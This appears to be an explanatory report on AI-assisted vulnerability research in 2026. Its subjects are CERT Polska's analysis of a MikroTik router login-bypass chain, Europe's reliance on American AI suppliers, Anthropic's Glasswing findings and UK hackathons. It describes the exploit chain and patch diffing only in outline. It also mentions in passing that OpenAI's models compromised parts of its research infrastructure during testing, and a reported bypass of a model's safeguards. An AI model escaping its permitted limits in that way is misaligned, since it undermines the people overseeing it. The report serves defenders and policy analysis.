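One change added a check on usernames. Another made the router look for a powerful account named "ops" each time it started. A company is unlikely to search its customers' routers for a specific account name without a reason, and CERT Polska took this rule as a sign that MikroTik might already know something about the attacks.

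Meanwhile, worried owners were posting their routers' logs on MikroTik's forum and on Reddit. Several logs showed a failed login, followed by the appearance of the "ops" account in the same session. Someone who fails to log in should not be able to create an account, but the new username check suggested how this might have happened. Within an hour, CERT Polska had identified a sixth vulnerability, CVE-2026-86060. It gave MikroTik the details and a working demonstration.

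Attackers were using the sixth flaw before MikroTik released a fix, and CERT Polska worked out what the flaw was only after that. Its work was still useful because owners needed an explanation of the danger. For the other five flaws, CERT Polska's search was preventive, meaning it aimed to find holes before anyone abused them. A short summary such as "AI helped find six flaws in MikroTik's software" omits this difference.

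However, the attackers did know about at least one of the five flaws. Their method also required CVE-2026-67279, which CERT Polska had apparently already reported privately. They may have found it on their own or learned of it in some other way, but private reporting did not keep it from them. This is a reason to fix flaws quickly, especially if AI models make it more likely that two groups will find the same flaw within weeks of each other.

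The role of AI in that one hour is less clear than some headlines suggest. Antipov's headline says that AI took the patch apart in an hour and found a way in without a password. *AI Helps Uncover MikroTrick Attack Chain in MikroTik RouterOS* (Paganini, 2026) says more cautiously that AI helped researchers uncover the chain within days. CERT Polska writes that "we" identified the flaw, and its warning credits the models with helping to find all six flaws. The agents had been comparing versions throughout the project, so they very probably helped here too. But the decisive clue was the odd sequence in the logs that router owners had supplied.

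CERT Polska published its warning earlier than planned, on 5 September, because people outside the team were already reconstructing some of the flaws from the public update. In the warning, it told administrators what to install and which traces to look for, and left out anything that would help someone automate the attack. It published the fuller technical account on 22 September, 19 days after the patches.

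### Two flaws that are dangerous together

Administrators can control a router through SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for encrypted remote access. The router is supposed to verify a user's identity before it opens a session. The session then has the rights of that user's account.

The first flaw, CVE-2026-67279, let a connection skip the end of the login check under certain conditions and reach the session stage before the user had proved their identity. This did not log the connection in as any particular user or give it any rights. The second flaw, CVE-2026-86060, was in how RouterOS handled usernames, and a specially crafted name could give a session full administrative rights.

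The system is like an office building where a guard checks identity cards at the entrance and a clerk further inside hands out keys. The first flaw lets a visitor walk past while the guard is still looking at the card. The visitor has no keys, but the clerk assumes that the guard has checked everyone who gets that far. The second flaw causes the clerk to misread a strangely written name on the form and hand over the master key.

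CERT Polska named the combination of the two flaws MikroTrick. It gives an attacker full control of the router without a password, a key or a completed login. The attack requires both flaws, so fixing either one should have been enough to stop it in this form. The released versions fix both, and CERT Polska confirmed that they prevent the attacks it had seen.

Early reports from CyberInsider, SC Media and Malwarebytes (*MikroTik router flaws allow takeover without a password*) described a different pair, CVE-2026-86060 and CVE-2026-67276. The second is one of the six flaws and also weakens the SSH login. RouterOS compared only part of a user's public key, so an attacker who knew the username and part of that user's key could log in with a forged one. MikroTrick doesn't require the attacker to know either.

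The mistake is understandable because the warning says that attackers were combining two flaws but doesn't name them, and it describes only the "three most important" of the six. CVE-2026-67276 and CVE-2026-86060 are among those three, and both concern SSH and have a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. The warning doesn't describe CVE-2026-67279. Its number was already public, and boit.pl's *MikroTik under fire* (2026) listed it with the others on 6 September, but readers could not tell that it was one of the two flaws being combined. The technical analysis of 22 September named the correct pair, and Antipov pointed out the confusion two days later.

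The wrong pair made the attack look harder than it was. An owner who had never set up an SSH key might have concluded that he was not at risk. The advice was the same for both pairs, so anyone who followed it was safe from either.

### What a patch reveals

MikroTik withheld the details, but anyone could still compare the old version of the software with the new one, a technique called patch diffing. In the library's booking program, the repaired version might have one extra line that checks whether a reservation belongs to the person viewing it. That line shows where the mistake was, so nobody has to search the entire program for it.

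The comparison is harder with compiled software. An update may contain hundreds of changes, most unrelated to security, and the comparison at first shows only which instructions differ. Someone has to match the old functions to the new ones, discard the harmless changes and work out what a new check is meant to prevent. An AI agent is well suited to this work, for defenders and attackers alike, because it can read every changed function and suggest why it changed.

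CERT Polska's hour was probably close to the fastest time possible in September. The team already had its laboratory, knew RouterOS well and had studied its login procedure. It also had the logs from real attacks and apparently knew the other half of the chain. A criminal starting with nothing would have needed longer, but a group that specialises in routers can make the same preparations and does not have to write a careful report or check the result on 24 releases.

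The delay matters because users update gradually. Suppose that 1,000 routers are vulnerable when a patch comes out, and that each day a tenth of the remaining owners install it. An attacker who needs a day to understand the patch would still have 900 routers to target, while one who needs 30 days would have about 40. Faster patch comparison therefore gives owners less time to update before attacks begin.

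ENISA's survey of IT service providers showed that many owners are slower than in this example. Gazeta Prawna's *CERT Polska uruchamia nowe narzędzia do ochrony przed cyberzagrożeniami* (2026), published by coincidence on the day of MikroTik's update, reported that criminals may now start using a flaw only a few hours after it is disclosed. The article was about a new knowledge portal and a new function in CERT Polska's online service, both meant to help organisations spot the most dangerous flaws in the technology they use.

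Attacks on RouterOS started before the patch was released, so defenders did not have even a few hours to install it first. Comparing the patched and unpatched versions could only help later attackers, because the first ones already knew about the flaws.

This weakens the case for keeping quiet after a release. Withholding details slows down less skilled attackers, which helps when thousands of routers are still open to attack. But the most capable attackers can work out the flaws from the patch, while ordinary administrators, who can't, have less reason to interrupt their work for an unexplained update. The lack of information also led to extensive speculation on MikroTik's forum. CERT Polska's compromise seems sensible. It told people that attacks were under way, which services to close and what to look for, but withheld details of how the attacks worked for another two and a half weeks.

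Administrators who could not install the patch immediately could block access to SSH and the other affected services from outside their trusted networks. CERT Polska also told them not to use the SSH client on an unpatched router, and described these steps as temporary.

### How many routers were exposed

The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for exposed systems, found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with SSH reachable on 5 September. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* quotes the foundation's post, which says "no vulnerability check". The scan did not establish which version of RouterOS the devices were running. Some owners had presumably updated by then, since the patches had come out two days earlier.

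The count therefore does not show how many routers were vulnerable, let alone hijacked, because Shadowserver did not check whether the devices were running an old version. Using hypothetical shares, about 86,000 would have been open to attack if 70% had been running an old version, but only about 37,000 if 30% had.

Most home users were in little danger. ThaiCERT's *Attacks Detected Exploiting MikroTik Router Vulnerabilities to Gain Unauthenticated System Control* (2026) explains that MikroTik's default firewall settings for home users block outside access to the ports in question. MikroTik said that most configurations were not at risk but recommended that everyone update. The exposed routers were mainly those whose owners had opened SSH to the internet, perhaps to manage a branch office remotely. Companies and town halls are more likely to do that than families, so the routers at risk may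 have been more important than one would expect from their number.

The number of victims is also unclear. All the successful attacks that CERT Polska had observed by 5 September came from one internet address, and it saw attempts from a second. One group could be responsible, but the logs that owners happened to share are a small sample. The American cybersecurity agency CISA later added RouterOS flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to a headline on Paganini's site, Security Affairs.

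Installing the update fixes the flaws but does not necessarily remove an intruder who is already inside. MikroTik's new versions check for known traces of a break-in, disable suspicious entries and mark the router as "Flagged". CERT Polska warns that a router without the mark may still be compromised, because the check recognises only some traces. Gridinsoft's *MikroTrick RouterOS Attacks* therefore advises owners to check separately whether the router was reachable and whether anyone has changed its settings.

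CERT Polska advises owners who find signs of a break-in to disconnect the router, save its logs and configuration, reset it to factory settings, rebuild it from a configuration they trust, and change all its passwords and keys. This takes a technician several hours, and some owners will skip it once they have installed the update. Antipov recalls that attackers who exploited earlier flaws in MikroTik routers kept control of some devices for years after the fixes came out. Some of those routers later became part of Mēris, a large network of hijacked devices that criminals used for further attacks.

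## Ukraine, France and Germany: relying on an American supplier

CERT Polska described its methods and findings in detail, but the public accounts of Ukrainian, French and German use come mostly from OpenAI. Those accounts include the date and purpose of Ukraine's access and the name of one model, but little about France and Germany beyond the fact that they have access. All three countries use a service that an American company runs, and in June 2026 the US government made another American company switch off a similar service within a day.

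### Three countries' access

On 23 September OpenAI announced that it would offer Daybreak to the Ukrainian government through the Ministry of Digital Transformation. Sasha Baker presented the offer on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly with Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco. The offer was meant to help Ukrainian teams find flaws in the software behind civilian infrastructure, then write and test fixes. By 17 November OpenAI was saying that Ukraine was already using Daybreak for this. The press accounts report no results, which is unsurprising because the work was then less than two months old.

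Ukraine's incident response team, CERT-UA, handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, about 16 a day, including attacks on hospital systems, energy companies and telecommunications. In Internetua's *Компанія OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a BBC report, Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos calls the country's cyber defenders strong but overstretched and welcomes anything that reinforces them.

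According to Stan, the BBC reported that the access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol. Blue, the lower tier, covers that model, so Ukraine may have only Blue access. In that case, the model would still refuse nearly all requests for working attacks. But Ukraine may also have one of the specialised Cyber models, since "includes" does not rule that out.

Zorz names ANSSI as the French user but refers only to "national agencies" in Germany. The Federal Office for Information Security is the most likely German user. OpenAI said in September that defenders in both countries were already using its cyber models, so their access began by 23 September. It may have begun much earlier, because two European countries already had GPT-5.5-Cyber when Poland got it in July. Neither Zorz nor Stan gives a tier, a task or a result for either country.

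An agency's model can also change under an existing arrangement. Digital Today's *OpenAI CSO says GTAC broader than Anthropic's Glasswing* quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as saying that GTAC, the company's programme for governments, provides "the latest models, not a specific model". Agencies get newer models without renegotiating, but they have to retest their agents after each change, and OpenAI decides when the changes come.

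### What OpenAI can see

Suppose a national agency uses an AI agent to review the software that controls a power company's substations. The agent opens a file on the agency's computer and sends the text to OpenAI's servers. The model sends back a command, the agent runs it, and the result also goes to the servers. After 100 steps, the servers have received the agency's instructions, much of the source code and the results of every test. If the agent found a flaw, they have also received a description of it before anyone has fixed it.

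Encryption protects this text as it crosses the internet, but the model has to process it in readable form. The customer's data-retention terms determine how long OpenAI stores it, and approval for Daybreak does not set those terms.

How an agency uses the system reveals information even without the text. A list of the programs the agency has reviewed shows roughly what software its government runs, and a burst of log analysis at three in the morning suggests that someone has broken in.

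This matters even if OpenAI behaves perfectly. A collection of unfixed flaws from several governments would attract attackers, and OpenAI's models have compromised parts of its research infrastructure during testing. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, also lets US authorities with a warrant or similar order demand data that an American company holds abroad.

Ukraine may consider it fair to give OpenAI information in return for a free service. According to Internetua, Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said that large technology companies help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get. OpenAI could use what it learns there about Russian methods to protect its other customers.

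OpenAI can close an account, retire a model, restore the ordinary refusals or end a discount. It has already closed GPT-5.5-Cyber to new users. A customer can prepare for most of these commercial decisions, but an order from the US government may leave no time for that.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The next day Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American.

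Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that models already on the market posed the same risk, and that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns that led to the order.

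The department relaxed the ban on 26 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports. He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Both models returned on 1 July, 18 days after Anthropic suspended them.

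This was the first time the United States had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to the legal site Lawfare. Until then, it had applied these controls to AI almost entirely by restricting chips. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick extended laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model.

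The legal basis is doubtful. American rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But a person who uses a model on Anthropic's servers receives answers, not a copy of the model, and the answers to future questions do not exist yet. The Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access alone does not count as a release, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out. A court might eventually have accepted this objection, but foreign defenders needed the models in June.

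OpenAI did not receive such an order, but it did limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of a CNBC report, cites two people who said that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

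By September OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol to Ukraine. The offer is modest evidence that the US government doesn't object in principle to friendly countries getting such models.

The American rules remain unclear. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that an executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing shortly before the action against Anthropic. The government has since developed a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models, which the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls voluntary "in name only". In October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is not known which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters more to ANSSI, which cannot prepare for the restrictions without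 seeing the text.

### What a similar order would mean for an ally

In the MikroTik case, for example, an 18-day interruption starting on 2 September, after the attacks had begun, would have cut CERT Polska off from OpenAI's models until 20 September. The agency would have had to compare MikroTik's old and new software and prepare its public warning without the models.

The team would still have had its laboratory and the logs from router owners. Its specialists would probably have found the sixth flaw, though perhaps in days instead of an hour. An agency that had let its expertise decline, or had never built a laboratory, would have been much worse off.

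NCIA would have a further problem because its staff come from many countries. Under an order like the one of 12 June, an American analyst could keep using the model while a Danish colleague could not. If OpenAI reacted as Anthropic did, both would lose access. Attackers would also read about the interruption in the news and know that it was a good time to attack.

The outcome may be milder than this. The June order covered two models, so an agency might be able to fall back on an older one. The US government might exempt close allies, although in June that took two weeks. It also has an interest in keeping foreign customers. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes a federal programme that promotes American AI abroad, and quotes an industry source who warned that foreign buyers will find it harder to commit if they think Washington can disable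 what they bought.

Ukraine would have the fewest options if it lost access. It is at war, belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, and would have to ask others to restore a service for which it apparently pays nothing.

### The European response

In July, ENISA (2026) expected that open-weight models might match the leading models' cyber abilities within 9 to 12 months, which would be between April and July 2027 if counted from publication. ENISA added that skilled security experts could already get comparable results with existing models.

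This is encouraging for an agency worried about dependence. But the estimate is rough, and the only source ENISA cites for either claim is a blog post by AISLE, which sells AI security tools. Even if an open-weight model catches up next spring with the leading models of July 2026, it may still be well behind November's GPT-6 Cyber.

The organisations that ENISA consulted wanted Europeans to have access to advanced models and to develop their own. European authorities hold incident reports, malware samples and records of past flaws that would be valuable for training defensive AI. ENISA suggests that, with anonymisation and a clear legal basis, they could use this data to build European models or offer it to suppliers in return for better terms. MacColl's remark about Ukraine suggests that suppliers would be interested in such data.

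The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 7 July, six days after Anthropic's models became available again. It notes that companies mainly develop frontier capabilities outside the EU and that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use them. It says safety may justify some limits, but unclear criteria can delay European authorities and operators of critical infrastructure.

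Its main answer is a "Blueprint" for access, due by the end of 2026. The Blueprint is to set out which European organisations should qualify, how to identify them and what security they need. It is also to include emergency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission will consider joint purchasing as well, which could give a small country's agency some of the bargaining power of a large one.

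The Blueprint will not place new obligations on suppliers, so OpenAI could follow it, ignore it, or follow it until Washington objected. The EU's AI Act doesn't solve this problem. It allows the Commission to fine the developer of a dangerous model or have the model withdrawn from the European market, but the difficulty here is that Europeans want a model they cannot get.

ENISA and the Commission's research centre plan a more practical measure, a secure platform where agencies and companies can try out models on cybersecurity tasks. It is also due by the end of the year. Participants will arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs. Agencies that test several models there will have some idea of what to switch to if their first choice becomes unavailable.

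Neither the Blueprint nor the platform is primarily for Ukraine or NATO. The Commission wants to work with like-minded partners, but Ukraine's ministry would need a separate arrangement to benefit.

### Four ways to depend less

An agency can use several suppliers, run open-weight models on its own machines, wait for European models or negotiate a better contract. The options protect against different things:

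| Arrangement | Order against one American company | Order against all American companies | Who receives the agency's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American supplier | Work with the model stops | Work with the model stops | The supplier |
| Several American suppliers | Work can move to another | Work with the models stops | Every supplier it uses |
| Open-weight model on own machines | Work continues | Work continues | Nobody outside the agency |
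| European supplier | Work continues | Work continues, if the supplier does not rely on American services | The supplier, under European law |
| American supplier with a stronger contract | Work stops, perhaps after some notice | Work stops, perhaps after some notice | The supplier, with limits on storage |

Using several suppliers is the easiest of these options to start. ENISA and CERT-EU already used models from several companies in their review, Ukraine has had AI tools from Google, and NCIA wants to compare competing products. An agency with both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would have lost only part of its capacity in June.

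One government has power over all the leading American companies, so a single decision could cut an agency off from two suppliers at once. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of an interruption in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is only 0.25%. But if a government decision affecting both accounts for four of those five percentage points, the chance is about 4%. The second supplier then helps much less than it seems to, and the agency has shown its code to two companies instead of one.

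Open-weight models offer the best protection against losing access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work. A government can discourage the next release, but it can't delete a copy already on a server in Paris. An agency that runs the model on its own servers also keeps the code under review in-house.

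The agency has to provide everything else, including powerful hardware, people to run it and safeguards against agents that act outside their permitted limits. A shortage of computing power already limited CCDCOE's small trial in 2025. Expansion may also require American chips, which the US government has long been willing to restrict.

An agency would often do better to combine American and open-weight models. OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense* recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems. OpenAI sells both kinds, but an agency could use an open-weight model on its own computers for the broad coverage. In a program of 10 million lines, that model might pick out 5,000 suspicious lines for an American model to examine. The supplier would then see only 0.05% of the code. The agency would reveal much less this way, though the reduction would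 be smaller than that percentage suggests, because those lines would be the most likely to contain a flaw.

European models are a long-term option. The Commission has awarded computing time to EUROPA, a consortium developing an open-source model in all 24 EU languages, and is working with France and Germany on a joint research effort. The EU is investing €200 million in AI for cybersecurity under its current budget. The Commission estimates that building frontier AI in Europe would cost hundreds of billions of euros, most of which would have to come from private investors. The two sums are for different purposes, but the gap between them shows why ANSSI can't wait for a European equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber. The Commission warns that without investment in frontier AI, Europe will depend on systems that "others can suddenly switch off".

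A contract can limit how long the supplier stores data, require notice before it retires a model, and guarantee that the customer can take its records elsewhere. These terms are worth having, and a paying agency is better placed to demand them than one using a free offer. But no contract would have kept Mythos 5 running for a French user on 14 June, because Anthropic would have had to break American law to honour it. An agency in that situation could expect a refund at most.

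### The case for using the American models now

The strongest reason not to wait is that a repaired flaw stays repaired. If OpenAI cut Poland off tomorrow, MikroTik's routers would not become vulnerable again. In this way, searching for flaws differs from buying gas, where the benefit ends when the supply does. An agency that expects to lose access in a year should arguably use the AI more heavily until then.

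The open-weight models that may free European agencies from American suppliers will also be available to criminals. Axios reported in September that the models' rapid progress was raising fears that AI-enabled attacks would come sooner than expected. If ENISA's estimate is right, defenders have until some time between April and July 2027 to fix the vulnerabilities that such models will be able to find.

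Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* quotes OpenAI's warning that the defender's window "will not stay open indefinitely". ENISA and the Commission, which do not sell AI models, also expect attackers to gain these abilities.

There is some evidence that the best models make a large difference. One organisation told ENISA that it had recorded about 80 CVEs in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026. With frontier tools, the number rose to about 500 a day. ENISA doesn't name the organisation or say how many of the flaws were serious, and 500 a day is more than most teams could repair. Still, an agency that refused such tools on principle would leave many of these flaws for someone else to find.

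The choice is even easier for Ukraine. A European model in 2029 will not help a hospital under attack this winter, and the risk that Washington may one day interrupt the service is small compared with the 16 incidents Ukraine faces each day.

The argument is weaker for work that has to continue without a break. An agency that relies on an American model to monitor its logs or respond to intrusions loses that protection if the service stops. It could sensibly use these models freely to find and repair flaws in open-source or commercial software, whose makers will publish the fixes anyway, and keep a local alternative for monitoring, emergencies and secret code. The agency also needs staff who can do the work by hand. It can test this by turning off the American models for a day without warning and giving staff an old incident to solve.

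## Two comparable efforts: Project Glasswing and the British government's hackathons

NATO has not published how many flaws it has found or fixed with AI, but two other efforts have released some figures of this kind. Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws its models find in open-source software as part of Project Glasswing, and nine British government organisations reported on a month of searching their own code.

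### Who gets into Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It lets selected organisations search their software for security flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic kept from general release because hackers could misuse it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

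In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet its security requirements, and that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Since October, members have been moving to the "Specialized Access" tier of a wider vetting programme similar to Daybreak's.

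NATO may also be a member of Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA received access. If so, either OpenAI's or Anthropic's models could have found a flaw that NATO fixes this year.

### What Anthropic publishes

Glasswing's partners mostly search their own products for flaws, and outsiders see little of the results. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. But *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that flaws Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own software don't appear in Anthropic's public ledger.

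The ledger covers Anthropic's own search of open-source software. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from the description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, and changing one word of the description would produce a different hash. If Anthropic found the missing check in the library's booking program, the ledger would first show only a hash and a date. The severity would be added once the volunteers had received the report. The program's name and the type of bug would appear when the disclosure period ended, and anyone could then recalculate the hash to check that Anthropic hadn't altered the description.

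A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

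### VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes

The security firm VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, found only 217 flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Most of the other entries were duplicates or withdrawn.

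The ledger's 217 fixes are 0.6% of all 37,966 possible flaws, but most of those flaws hadn't been reported to maintainers. Of the findings that the ledger lists as reported, 4% are marked fixed. The share would be 12% with the dashboard's 629 fixes, which include every fix released after a report, even if the maintainer never replied. Anthropic's glossary doesn't explain why the ledger marks only 217 as fixed.

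The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found just 15 new fixes between early September and November. But the dashboard showed 421 fixes in September, as Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and that total has since risen by 208. Fixes are continuing, but Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws in the same two months.

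The number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase mainly shows that the company had counted many bugs twice. Garrity instead takes it as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. His September article gives better evidence for this, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

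### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic did not reply to Poireault before his article came out. In May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported, the company gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time a software maker gets before the details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked the company to slow down.

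The first reason still applies to many reports, because the number in the ledger has more than doubled since early September. The overload has probably worsened. KIberblick reports that Stenberg's curl project has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since 26 October, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

Anthropic also has a queue of possible flaws awaiting human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 by October, and that the company remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them, which shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) therefore recommends the service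 only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, with patching as one of three priorities.

### Better at attacking, perhaps not at searching

How much of this flood of findings is due to a better model? Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* in June 2026. The review separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. It combines about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of them about exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a margin of error of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

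The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of published high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for enough searches. In curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

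Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage may be that it wastes less of people's time, because a model that can write a working attack can test a suspected flaw before reporting it. Epoch AI also considers it better than earlier models at judging severity, though it still overrates it. Garrity found that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%.

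The review predates the newest models from both companies, so it doesn't show how well those models search for flaws. Its point about spending still applies to NATO. If the alliance finds more flaws this year, the reason may be 300 billion tokens a month rather than any special ability of OpenAI's models.

### The British hackathons

The British government's experiment was much smaller. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a joint body of the National Cyber Security Centre and the technology department, held weekly hackathons for nine government organisations over a month. Specialists from the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, also took part. The Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings and a £13,000 bill for tokens.

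The teams searched the government's public code, not its live systems. Officials had already cleared this code for publication, so they could send it to AI companies with little further review. An agency with secret code can't so easily avoid the problem of giving suppliers access to it.

Each team got access to models and built its own method. One used six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous one's work. In one case, an agent lowered a flaw's rating after finding that a backup mechanism was in place. A person still checked every line. Another team ran ordinary scanners first, then had models read the code behind the warnings and look for ways to combine several weaknesses into one attack. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude.

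The case study mentions Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as recent advances but doesn't list which models the teams used. It concludes that the choice of model mattered less than the method, since many near-frontier models are about equally good at scanning code. This fits Epoch AI's doubts about Mythos and suggests that NCIA could learn as much from comparing methods as from comparing suppliers.

The findings included critical weaknesses that could let attackers bypass a login, read private data or run their own commands. The worst one described was in old automation for an important digital service. Anyone could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change, and the automation would run part of the comment as a command. An attacker could then have stolen access keys and altered the code. The usual protection against unknown contributors checked proposed changes but not comments, so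 it didn't help.

Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The case study doesn't break the findings down by severity or give the total number fixed. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, overstates the result by writing that the government "discovered and patched hundreds". Some of the 407 were already known and covered by other safeguards.

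The tokens cost about £32 per finding, or $43 at Muncaster's exchange rate. At that cost per finding, $215,000, the lower of the illustrative monthly bills for NATO's peak, would produce about 5,000 findings. NATO should expect fewer, because a first search of code picks up the easy flaws, leaving harder ones for later searches. The £32 also excludes the salaries of the people taking part.

### Why fixing takes longer

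Once the two volunteers have reproduced the flaw in the booking program, the obvious repair is to check who is opening the confirmation page. The separate address where visitors can download a reservation as a PDF needs the same check, and the library's staff must still be able to see every reservation. The volunteers test all of this, release a new version and wait for the library's contractor to install it.

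AI can also write the repair, though not yet reliably on hard cases. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. Both models rarely produced a complete repair, meaning one that closed every known route of attack without changing anything else. Often they closed only some of the routes, which in the booking program would mean protecting the page but not the PDF. Six vulnerabilities are a small sample, and both companies have since released better models, but a maintainer would be unwise to publish such a patch untested.

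Organisations can fix vulnerabilities faster when they own the code. Anthropic says business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own software and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The British departments were also repairing their own software.

Installing patches is often the slowest step. In ENISA's survey, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. These providers run systems for other organisations, as Zorz notes, so one slow provider leaves all its customers exposed. Some operators may turn to automatic patching because approval takes too long, but a bad update can bring down the system.

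### How a backlog grows

The team behind OpenSSL, the encryption library, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August it was getting roughly 70, according to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Suppose that another team has the same increase and can deal with 20 reports a month. At nine a month it had time to spare. At 70, it falls behind by 50 every month:

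| End of month | Reports received so far | Dealt with | Backlog | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 months |
| 2 | 140 | 40 | 100 | 5 months |
| 3 | 210 | 60 | 150 | 7.5 months |
| 6 | 420 | 120 | 300 | 15 months |

Early in the second month, the wait for a new report passes 90 days, so its details could become public before anyone on the team has looked at it. Doubling the team's capacity would only slow the growth, leaving a backlog of 180 reports after six months. Even if new reports then fell back to nine a month, the original team would need more than two years to clear its backlog of 300.

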